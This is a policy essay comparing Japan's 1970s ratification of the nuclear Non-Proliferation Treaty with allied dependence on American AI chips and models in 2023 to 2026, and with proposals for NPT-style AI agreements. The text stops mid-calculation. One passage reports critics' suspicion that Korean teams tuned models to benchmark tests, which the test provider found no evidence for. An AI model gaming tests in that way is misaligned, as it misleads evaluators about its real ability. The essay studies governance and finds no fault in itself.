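Relying largely on declassified American cables, O'Mahoney argued in 2020 that American and Canadian leverage was crucial to the ratifications he studied, though he does not claim it was the only cause. He accepts that Japan's main concern was its supply of civilian nuclear energy and that it was also negotiating with the IAEA. He argues that after India's test, American officials corrected the impression Nixon had given and encouraged the Japanese to worry about their nuclear supplies.

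He adds evidence from the Diet, citing a 2003 study by Ogawa. The future of the nuclear industry was one of the four main issues in the debates of May 1975 and March 1976. A government representative told the lower house's foreign affairs committee that suppliers had tightened their rules for non-members since the Indian test, and that this would harm Japanese nuclear power unless Japan ratified. The government was therefore making the fuel argument in public, although it was also trying to win votes.

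The chronology weakens the last step of O'Mahoney's argument, which presents Miki's personal assurance to Ford that he would ratify as a response to American messages. Miki had announced his intention in January 1975, weeks before Ingersoll's formal message. American encouragement may have reached him earlier, since Kissinger had already favoured ratification in public, but no known document shows that it determined his decision.

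Some of the outside pressure also came at Japanese request. Nishibori had asked the Americans for a word from Ford. The former Australian diplomat Gregory Clark, in his memoir *Life Story*, recalls that Gough Whitlam's government also wanted Japan to ratify, and that someone in Miki's faction asked Australia to say so publicly. This is one man's recollection, but if he is right, Japanese supporters of the treaty were using foreign governments against their own opponents. A simple account of suppliers coercing a customer would leave this out.

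### The Japanese files

The Japanese evidence became much richer when a research project led by Yoko Iwama published the 27 Foreign Ministry documents that Takeda introduces. They show that officials saw progress on the conditions of 1970 earlier than the public debate suggested. In May 1973 the ministry's United Nations Bureau already saw significant progress on all three. On disarmament it cited the treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed and the American-Soviet arms talks. On security it cited better relations between the superpowers, France's statement that it would not act against the NPT's aims, and China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. On civilian nuclear work it could cite Euratom's new agreement with the IAEA, although the IAEA had not yet promised Japan the same terms.

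The bureau could have used this list to argue for ratification three years before Japan ratified the treaty. That counts against the view that the government was simply waiting for its conditions to be met.

In a January 1975 memorandum, held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the ministry warned that further hesitation would hurt Japan's image, weaken the treaty system and put Japan at a disadvantage in civilian nuclear work. It also reported that the West German and Dutch parliaments had finished their approval procedures. Fuel was thus one of several arguments, and officials also worried about being left behind.

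Each set of documents has a bias. The Japanese papers come from the Foreign Ministry, which wanted to ratify, and contain little about Miki's reasons or the thinking in the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. The American cables record what Japanese officials chose to tell a government whose help some of them wanted. Fears about fuel appear in both sets, so they are hard to dismiss as something the Japanese said only to please the embassy.

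### Scholars who doubt that aid bought membership

Dane Swango rejects the idea that the NPT exchanged nuclear aid for a promise not to build weapons. He argues in a 2014 article that if there had been such a bargain, the negotiators would have shared an understanding of it. He found no such understanding in the diplomatic documents, as O'Mahoney reports, and concluded that the United States was unwilling to use fuel supplies to coerce states into joining.

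*The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the journal issue in which Swango's article appeared. Eliza Gheorghe was convinced by Swango's argument that Article IV was hardly a concession, because the United States went on distributing nuclear help according to its broader interests. In Nicholas Miller's slightly different reading of the article, Washington did try to use its position as a supplier to encourage countries to join the treaty, but it is unclear how credible the inducement was.

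Japan's history in the 1960s supports Swango's argument. In 1968, two years before Japan signed the treaty, the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for a list of Japanese power reactors and did not make signature a condition. During the negotiations, Japanese officials asked mainly for assurances that the treaty would not interfere with supplies and research they already had, and did not demand new help in exchange for signing.

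But Swango was writing about the treaty's design, so his conclusion does not settle what happened after India's test. Rebecca Davis Gibbons finds in *Supply to Deny* (2019) that most major suppliers then made their help conditional on recipients joining non-proliferation agreements. The two findings are compatible if the suppliers changed their behaviour. In Japan's case, Canada fits that change better than the United States, which never stated a condition in its messages to Tokyo.

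Matthew Fuhrmann's statistics cover a much wider range of countries and show no general advantage for treaty members. O'Mahoney replies that a threat that works is never carried out. Suppose ten countries all buy fuel from one supplier. The supplier would cut off five of them if they stayed outside the treaty, so those five join. The other five stay outside, and the supplier keeps selling to them because it values them for other reasons. All ten receive fuel, so a comparison of members and non-members shows no difference, even though the threat brought in half the group.

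The reply does less to explain Fuhrmann's other result, that NPT membership sometimes made a cooperation agreement less likely. Fuhrmann studied which countries received technology and agreements, whereas Japanese power companies already had an agreement and worried about future deliveries under it.

According to O'Mahoney, the historians James Cameron and Or Rabinowitz concluded from Kissinger's advice against "heavy pressure" that the United States had not played an important part in Japan's ratification. That goes too far, because even quiet messages from Washington can matter when opponents of the treaty have been claiming American support. Washington could improve the supporters' chances just by no longer helping the opponents' case.

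### Alliance, norms and party

Gibbons (2022), in *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT*, treats American diplomacy as decisive in Japan, although she accepts that domestic economic politics fits parts of the case. According to a review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, which contains the chapter, she expects states closely tied to the United States to respond to undemanding methods such as ordinary diplomacy, and holdouts to require more demanding ones. Her account fits the messages of 1974 to 1976 well but fits 1973 poorly, because Japan refused the one clear American request of that year. It also gives little reason to expect that the White House would itself advise delay, as it did.

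Other scholars explain treaty membership by norms. Japan's aversion to nuclear weapons helps explain why the government did not build a bomb, but the same aversion existed while ratification was delayed. It also did not stop Sato from telling President Johnson that Japan should have the bomb if China did, a remark O'Mahoney quotes from Maria Rublee's work on norms. Norms probably mattered more by making the government afraid of looking suspicious, which the ministry put first among the disadvantages of delay.

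Doubts about American protection, by contrast, discouraged ratification. The dissertation *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* traces Japanese interest in a nuclear option to nationalism and to fear that the United States would abandon Japan when the security treaty's fixed term ended in 1970. That helps to explain why Japan hesitated around the time it signed. By 1976 the alliance had lasted six years beyond that date, and conservatives were asking for reassurance after the fall of South Vietnam.

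An older debate concerns who made Japanese policy. *Japan's Ratification Of The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1981), another dissertation, began from the popular model of a united elite of the LDP, the bureaucracy and big business. The ratification fits that model poorly, because the LDP held it up for more than a year and a half after August 1974, even though the nuclear industry and the diplomats responsible for the treaty both supported it by then.

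### Six facts against two explanations

The table compares six facts with the two explanations. If inducement explains the ratification, Japan should have moved toward it soon after a valuable concession. If dependence explains it, Japan should have moved when Washington applied pressure or fuel supplies looked uncertain.

| Fact | Inducement explanation | Dependence explanation | What the dates allow |
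|---|---|---|---|
| The IAEA promised inspections equal to Euratom's in November 1973 | Fits, since Japan had named this condition and won it | Does not explain why Japan could hold out for it | Ratification took another 31 months |
| Nixon and Kissinger advised delay in 1972 and 1973 | Explains the wait only through the unfinished inspection terms | Fits, since Japan waited while Washington seemed not to mind | The inspection talks overlap with most of the period |
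| From 1971, fuel contracts let Washington end supply over its NPT duties | Fits badly, since the clause offered Japan nothing | Fits, since the ministry cited it as a reason to join | Japan lived with the clause for about five years |
| Ford publicly confirmed American protection in August 1975 | Fits weakly, since only the public form was new | Fits, since only Washington could reassure the conservatives | The Diet returned to the treaty seven months later |
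| Miki became prime minister in December 1974 | Does not predict it | Does not predict it | He announced his intention within weeks |
| Five Euratom countries ratified in May 1975 | Fits, since Japan's competitors had accepted similar inspections | Fits, since Japan was more isolated and Italy had yielded to suppliers | Japan's government had submitted the treaty a week earlier |

The most useful test of the two explanations is the period between November 1973 and May 1974. Japan had been promised equal inspections, Washington still seemed indifferent, and India had not yet tested a nuclear device. The inducement explanation predicts movement toward ratification in those six months, while the dependence explanation predicts delay. Japan delayed, and opponents in the cabinet cited Washington's lack of enthusiasm. The test is imperfect because six months is a short time for a divided party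 to act, and Japan still had to organise its own inspection system.

The inspection terms count against the simplest version of the dependence explanation. A government with no choice would have had to accept what the IAEA offered, but Japan refused to ratify until it was promised equal treatment, and the IAEA made concessions. Dependence limited how long Japan could comfortably stay out of the treaty, but Japan could still bargain over the terms of joining.

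Miki's arrival is the hardest fact for both explanations to account for, because he moved faster than Tanaka had. Tanaka's government had apparently also announced that it intended to ratify, so Miki's contribution was to submit the treaty and use political capital on it.

### Would Japan have ratified anyway?

O'Mahoney recognizes that he has to rule out the possibility that Japan would have ratified when it did without American or Canadian diplomacy, and his evidence makes that timing unlikely. Without the American reversal, Nakasone and others could have kept claiming that Washington preferred delay, and Arita would not have had the public assurance he wanted. Even with those advantages, Miki needed most of his time in office, which ended in December 1976, to get the treaty through.

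Japan might still have joined later if it had not ratified when it did. In early 1975 Nishibori told Zurhellen that if Japan did not ratify then, it never would, but he wanted American help quickly and so had reason to exaggerate. The pressure on Japan to join was also growing. In 1977 Prime Minister Fukuda needed Carter's consent to open the Tokai plant, and he would have had a much weaker case if Japan had still been outside the treaty. From 1980, American law also required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear work before they could import American nuclear fuel. Japan might have met that rule without joining the treaty, since safeguards already covered almost all its nuclear material, but staying out would by then have spared it hardly any inspections.

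A delay until some time between 1977 and 1980 therefore seems more likely than a refusal. The second review conference, in 1980, would have given supporters a new deadline like the one they used in 1975. This is a guess, and Spain's history is evidence against it. Spain also bought American reactors and hosted American bases, yet it did not join until 1987. But Spain had never signed the treaty, while Japan had promised to consider ratification and had spent years negotiating the terms.

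The answer changes if we also suppose that India had not tested. Japan would then have faced less pressure from suppliers and less resistance at home. According to O'Mahoney, the West German and Dutch parliaments had approved the treaty before the test, and Japan had its promise from the IAEA. Miki, or even Tanaka, might have ratified at about the same time. Much of the effect of the leverage that O'Mahoney calls crucial may have been to repair damage from the same test that prompted it.

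It is much harder to estimate when Japan would have ratified if it had not depended on American fuel. The companies would have lost their main reason for supporting the treaty, and the ministry would have had to rely on arguments about Japan's image, the alliance and the stability of the treaty system. Those arguments had been available since 1970 but had not persuaded the LDP on their own.

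## 2023 to 2026: what American allies depend on to build frontier AI

In the mid-1970s Japan got most of its enriched uranium from the United States. Japan and several other American allies now want their own AI models and plan to train them mostly on chips from one American company, Nvidia. Developers train a frontier model by running thousands of these linked chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), in a data centre for weeks or months. Specialists use the word "compute" for the chips and data centres together.

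### Japan's national model

On 30 June 2026 Japan's industry ministry chose a group led by SoftBank, a telecoms and investment company, to develop a Japanese foundation model, a general model that others can adapt to particular tasks. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that the government will pay up to 1 trillion yen over five years. It committed 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026 and made the rest conditional on progress. On 16 July the group launched a company called Noetra, with 44 shareholders including Sony, Honda and NEC.

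The project has a narrower aim than the American frontier models. The ministry wants a model that can serve as the basis for controlling robots, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). Noetra plans to draw on Japanese manufacturers' data and sell the model to factories and carmakers. Its president presents the model as a third option beside American and Chinese AI. The company expects to publish a first model by March 2027.

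Japan's government will spend public money on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips and install them in Sakai, near Osaka, by 2028. The chip count comes from a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」* (2026). At the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Japan should build this kind of infrastructure at home. The data centre will be in Japan, but Japan will have to buy from Nvidia again each time it wants to add or replace chips.

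Japanese officials also worried about China. Head Topics' *経産省、国産AI開発へ5年で1兆円超支援へ 海外依存脱却狙う* reports that ten companies in a state-subsidised programme built on existing models, and that four of the ten used Chinese ones. The main fear was that foreign developers would absorb the know-how in Japanese manufacturers' data.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, planned to start developing a second Japanese model, Sawara, in November 2026 and to release a small version in early 2027. Its chief executive, David Ha, says that Japan cannot take access to American and Chinese models for granted in security work, according to Realtid's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*. Sakana's earlier products depend on such models. Its Fugu system combines language models from several developers, some of them American, and its Namazu model adapts models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

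Japan is also funding an alternative to Nvidia's chips. In October 2026 a state funding agency selected Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that designs AI processors, for a five-year research project. An American partner, Tenstorrent, will design part of the processor, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN and Tenstorrent Selected for NEDO Project on xPU Design and Development* (2026). The companies intend to commercialise the results afterwards, so the project is unlikely to reduce Japan's reliance on Nvidia before the 2030s.

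### South Korea's two programmes

South Korea started earlier and has already changed course. In June 2025 its science ministry launched a competition to build a Korean foundation model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Five teams entered, and three remained by August 2026, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027. It valued the GPUs it was lending the three teams at about 120 billion won for six months, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026).

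That was a small sum for the results. In August Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of language models. All four Korean entries scored above 31, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). The ministry still eliminated Motif because evaluators gave it lower marks for usability. Critics had suggested that companies were tuning their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

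Artificial Analysis changed its scoring in September, and its announcement of the new version put two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in the lead at 53. The Korean and American figures come from different scales, so the gap is not simply six points. The ministry believes the gap has widened. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Ryu was defending the competition against critics and credited it with lifting a Korean model to third place in Artificial Analysis's world rankings.

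The ministry therefore planned a separate frontier programme. The government would invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), which participating companies would have to match. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, describes the goal as competing with the leading Chinese open models, which is more modest than catching the Americans. The government set aside 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion for training data, so more than four-fifths of the public money would go towards American chips. According to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, the programme was due to start in March 2027, but the National Assembly first had to approve the budget.

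### Britain and France

Britain has no state programme on this scale to train a frontier model. In 2025 the government announced a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British companies, and it opened a public supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Britain's strongest laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to the American company Alphabet.

Britain's main asset is expertise in testing. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, examined the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the company released the model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

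France relies on a private company, Mistral, which develops general-purpose models and announced in 2025 that it would install 18,000 Nvidia chips in a data centre south of Paris. In June 2026 Mistral was seeking money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. The gap indicates how much less Mistral can spend on compute, but it is a poor guide to the quality of Mistral's models because valuations reflect what investors expect.

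### American rules on chips

Washington has mostly treated these four countries as trusted buyers. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and France, could buy advanced AI chips largely without restriction. Most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, the numbers a model learns in training, but largely exempted the same allies.

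Even a company from a top-tier ally had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI compute within the top tier if it wanted a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. This let Washington influence where allied companies put chips they had already bought.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and write a simpler one. It then dealt with many countries individually. The older controls on China stayed in force, but they generally did not require a licence to sell AI chips to the four allies.

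Washington has not treated its allies alike. In December 2024 it extended its export controls to some foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for China. It exempted Japan, which had restricted its own exports of such equipment in 2023, but not South Korea. The same measures required licences for the advanced memory chips that Korean companies sold to China. An ally could thus avoid American controls by adopting similar rules itself.

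The United States also signed memoranda on cooperation in AI and other technologies with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea that October. They did not guarantee a supply of chips or models. The British memorandum depended on progress in a separate trade agreement, and Washington reportedly suspended it in December 2025 because of trade disputes. A quarrel outside AI could therefore interrupt cooperation on AI.

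### Asking for Mythos

In 2026 allied governments began to seek access to American models as well as chips. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April and gave it to only about 50 organisations, because its ability to find software flaws could also help attackers. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, called the threat to banks imminent.

On 12 May officials from Japan's three largest banks met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo, and he signalled that Washington would consider giving them access to the Mythos AI model. The Japanese government had also asked for access, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Katayama said in The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI* that Bessent had promised the government and financial institutions access within two weeks.

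On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions were among them. Citing the Financial Times, Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* also lists France and South Korea among the countries with access.

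The best evidence of the terms is the Japanese Financial Services Agency's transcript of Katayama's remarks that day, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). She credited the access to a commitment between the two finance ministries, although the contracts were between private companies. When a reporter asked about fees, she said that the government had paid nothing and would stay out of the companies' arrangements. She also said that Anthropic was a private company, "even if the government is taking a leading role". She mentioned no Japanese concession in return for the access.

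She also thought the American side had found it difficult to coordinate on classified and defence matters, and she mentioned an earlier disclosure about access for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Her remark suggests that Washington considered these partners separately from Japan, but she did not say they had received the model first.

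Japan had a second source. Its largest banks had just received GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model with similar abilities, according to Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. Both suppliers were American, so this protected Japan if one company refused access but not if the US government did.

### Eighteen days without the newest models

On 12 June, ten days after Katayama's announcement, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. The company disabled both models worldwide to make sure it complied. It said the government had given no details of its security concern in writing, and that officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this justified withdrawing the model.

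The order made no exception for allies, whereas the 2025 tier rule had given them special treatment on model weights. British users lost Fable along with everyone else, although Britain's testers had examined it before its release. It is less clear what Japan lost. Anthropic stated that its other models were unaffected, which should have included the earlier Mythos Preview that Japan had just received, but Clubic reports that the Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5. Both accounts could be right if some partners had already moved to Mythos 5.

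A G7 summit opened in France three days later. Several delegations discussed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a "trusted partner" status that would restore access for approved countries and companies. National cybersecurity authorities would vet organisations in advance, according to a diplomat in Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA*. The leaders reached no agreement, and Clubic reports that Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption.

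President Emmanuel Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Canada's leader saw the order as a warning about relying on a few American companies. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington because he wanted all countries to benefit from the technology.

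American users got Mythos 5 back first. Fortune (2026) reports that in late June Lutnick told Anthropic it could release the model to "certain trusted partners". These were around 100 American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

The department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to DW. He settled these terms with Anthropic, so allied governments gained no right to be notified or to object.

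In June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers could offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI 'kill switch' become reality at G7* (2026) describes the order as a switch that Washington held over its allies. The dates and wording show that Washington could cut them off within hours, but the evidence does not show that it meant to pressure them. The stated reason was security, American customers lost the models too, and there is no sign that Washington asked any ally for anything in exchange for restoring access.

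A supplier can also withdraw a model faster than it can withdraw chips. If Nvidia stopped selling to Japan, the GPUs in Sakai would keep working, and the loss would affect the country gradually as it needed more or newer chips. Anthropic's customers reach Mythos through computers they do not control, so they would have no stock to fall back on if Anthropic cut off access.

During the cutoff, Sakana AI and 360 Security of Beijing each launched a model positioned as an alternative to Anthropic's, according to Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. In September the South Korean government chose a group led by Naver Cloud to develop a national cybersecurity model. The group is building two complementary models, one mainly for defence and one for offence, to detect and answer attacks.

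Naver's group plans to train its models on more than 4,500 GPUs, all of them from Nvidia according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). This may make Korea less dependent on American AI models, but it will require more American chips.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, before a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Bessent said that the two governments had established a dialogue on AI. The United States had also proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after the summit the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence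 Dialogue" and said that the two governments would meet by November. The dialogue does not include American allies.

Several allies wanted a broader arrangement. That same month 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which proposed mandatory testing and a possible United Nations body to verify compliance. The declaration came out days before the summit, so it is better evidence of what these governments wanted than of their reaction to the outcome.

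*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, contrasts the declaration with "a duopoly's switchboard" between Washington and Beijing. It does not specify whether Japan, South Korea, Britain or France signed. Macron's complaints in June were about access to American models, so they reveal little about his view of the talks with China.

Allies have a practical reason to worry that they may not learn what the United States and China have agreed. In November, Trump and Xi met again in China. Bessent then told a television interviewer that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Japan has had a bad experience with such diplomacy before, when Nixon surprised it in 1971 by announcing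 that he would visit China. There is no public evidence that Washington kept Tokyo uninformed this time.

### What Nvidia needs from Japan and South Korea

The United States also depends on its allies. Nvidia's AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Only three companies make it in large quantities, and two of them, SK hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The third, Micron, is American and could not quickly replace both.

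Japan is strongest in the earlier stages of production. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits on silicon. Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that apply them, and Lasertec, also Japanese, supplies equipment for inspecting the masks that carry the most advanced circuit patterns.

Japan has used this position against another American ally. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, it tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korea's chip and display industries needed. Korean companies developed other sources for some of them, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

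A similar move against the United States would be harder. Korean memory makers earn much of their income from Nvidia, and Washington already controls some of their sales to China because the companies use American technology. The chips Seoul and Tokyo have ordered for their national models also need this memory, so cutting off Nvidia would delay their programmes.

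## What an ally could ask for before joining an AI agreement

No international agreement in force in December 2026 limits how powerful an AI model a country may train, but governments have signed agreements on other aspects of AI. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, adopted the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories agreed to act together against smuggling, technology theft and economic coercion. France was not among them. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to join later.

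China has backed a different body. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights and democracy but not national defence.

The two leading powers have agreed on few details. VOA reports that the system they discussed in September for warning each other of AI incidents was still not operating in mid-November. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. An ally therefore has no treaty text to bargain over yet, but several detailed proposals exist, some modelled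 on the NPT.

### Proposals modelled on the NPT

In 2023 the United Nations secretary-general, the Pope and others called for an AI equivalent of the IAEA. A year later, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Klein and Patrick examined the NPT's bargain as a model for AI. Under that bargain, states gain access to a technology by accepting limits and inspections.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier models, check compliance and help spread the technology's benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large quantities only to states that met the agency's standards. An ally would open its data centres to inspection and, in return, gain permission to buy chips and continue training frontier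 models.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out a much stricter draft treaty, with a preamble based on the NPT's. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the paper defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and monitor those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Non-members could not have AI chips at all.

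These proposals differ greatly in how much an ally would have to give up. Japan had no nuclear weapons to give up when it joined the NPT, and it kept its whole civilian nuclear programme. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an ally could keep using today's models and develop narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but would have to abandon the frontier model that its national programme was trying to build.

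*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) suggests another incentive, in which states with a safety certificate would restrict trade in AI products with states that lacked one. It also suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could attract countries behind the frontier. Ideas for sharing profits are less developed. Belfield mentions a French commission's "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, which would offer little to Japan or Britain.

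### Equal inspection and trade secrets

Japan asked for inspections no more burdensome than Euratom's. An ally would probably compare its laboratories' treatment with that of American and Chinese laboratories, its strongest competitors. Belfield expects an inspection agency to begin with American allies and without China, so Chinese laboratories might face no inspections. The ally could more realistically ask for the same treatment as American laboratories.

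The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same training limits for every member, which is fairer than the NPT's division of members into two classes. But only the United States and China would sit on its governing council at first, each with a veto, whereas the IAEA's 35-member board includes Japan. The council could admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", so Japan and South Korea, which supply the chip industry, have a reason to ask for seats before they join.

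Only an inspection body could grant equal treatment, and none exists for AI. Japan, South Korea, Britain and France belong to an international network of government AI testing institutes, whose members could agree on common testing methods. An ally could depend on a promise of equal treatment only if the United States also bound its private laboratories by law and published the terms they accepted, so that the ally could compare them with its own.

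How well an agreement can protect trade secrets depends on what inspectors need to know. To check how much computation a laboratory has done, an agency could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer would suggest that a chip was busy with an undeclared run. Belfield notes that this would not reveal what the chip was computing. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to confirm that monitored runs use only approved training methods. Those methods are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets, so an ally could reasonably accept a count of its computation but resist a review of its training methods.

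Governments have rejected inspections for this reason before. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Remote checks might ease this fear, but Scher and colleagues consider the technology immature and expect inspectors to need physical access to chips at first.

### Supply and protection

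Japan wanted a secure supply of fuel, and an ally would want a secure supply of chips and access to the best models. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a compliant country would be allowed to buy chips, but nobody would have to sell them. A stronger promise would combine export licences issued years in advance with purchase contracts that bound the manufacturer. The licences would be much like the American consent to Japanese reprocessing in 1988.

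Washington would have to issue the licences, and its recent conduct gives allies reason for caution. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day the Commerce Department announced new controls to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in foreign data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the controls require licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries but exempt companies based in the United States. Later that week Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforced that, allies could still buy chips for their own data centres but could not rely on American cloud companies to build them.

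Japan and South Korea could ask for a guaranteed supply of finished processors in exchange for guaranteeing the supply of their chemicals, equipment and memory chips. Each side could then retaliate if the other broke its promise. Britain and France have less to withhold.

The proposal closest to a security guarantee is in Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). It describes rules, enforced by features built into chips, for sharing access to leading models, perhaps at a market price. States could also hold a mutual veto over some training runs or deployments, which would let weaker states press the leaders to slow down or share technology.

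The states with the leading models would have to grant these rights, and chip designers would have to build the controls. Aarne and Petrie also consider an agreement to hold military forces at roughly their current size, but warn that it could stop being enough if the members' technology and economic strength diverged greatly. Unlike a defence treaty, none of these arrangements would oblige anyone to defend an ally.

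### Review, exit and late ratification

In 1966 Japan wanted the NPT to last about five years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends the same initial term for an agreement that caps training computation. During those years a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

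Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, one month more than the NPT requires. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to match the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

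An ally could write an exit clause into a treaty fairly easily, but using it might be difficult. If the ally left to build models that required American chips, it could lose the means to train them, much as Japan would have risked its reactor fuel by quitting the NPT. Regular reviews may therefore be more useful, especially under the draft by Scher and colleagues. Its technical director could lower the training limits immediately for thirty days, after which the American and Chinese council members would decide whether to keep the change.

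Countries commonly sign treaties before ratifying them. Japan, Britain and the United States have all signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which requires separate ratification. A future AI treaty could allow the same interval, but the interval's value would depend on how members treated countries that had signed but not ratified. The United States kept supplying nuclear fuel to Japan after Japan had signed the NPT but before it ratified. An AI treaty that denied chips to non-members might cut off signatories that had not yet ratified as soon as it took effect, so an ally should ask for signatories to keep their access for a stated period.

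### A national laboratory asked to accept inspectors

Suppose an ally's national laboratory has computing capacity equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOP a second at the precision Scher and colleagues use. If the laboratory achieves half that speed, the cluster performs about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, and a sixty-day training run uses about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

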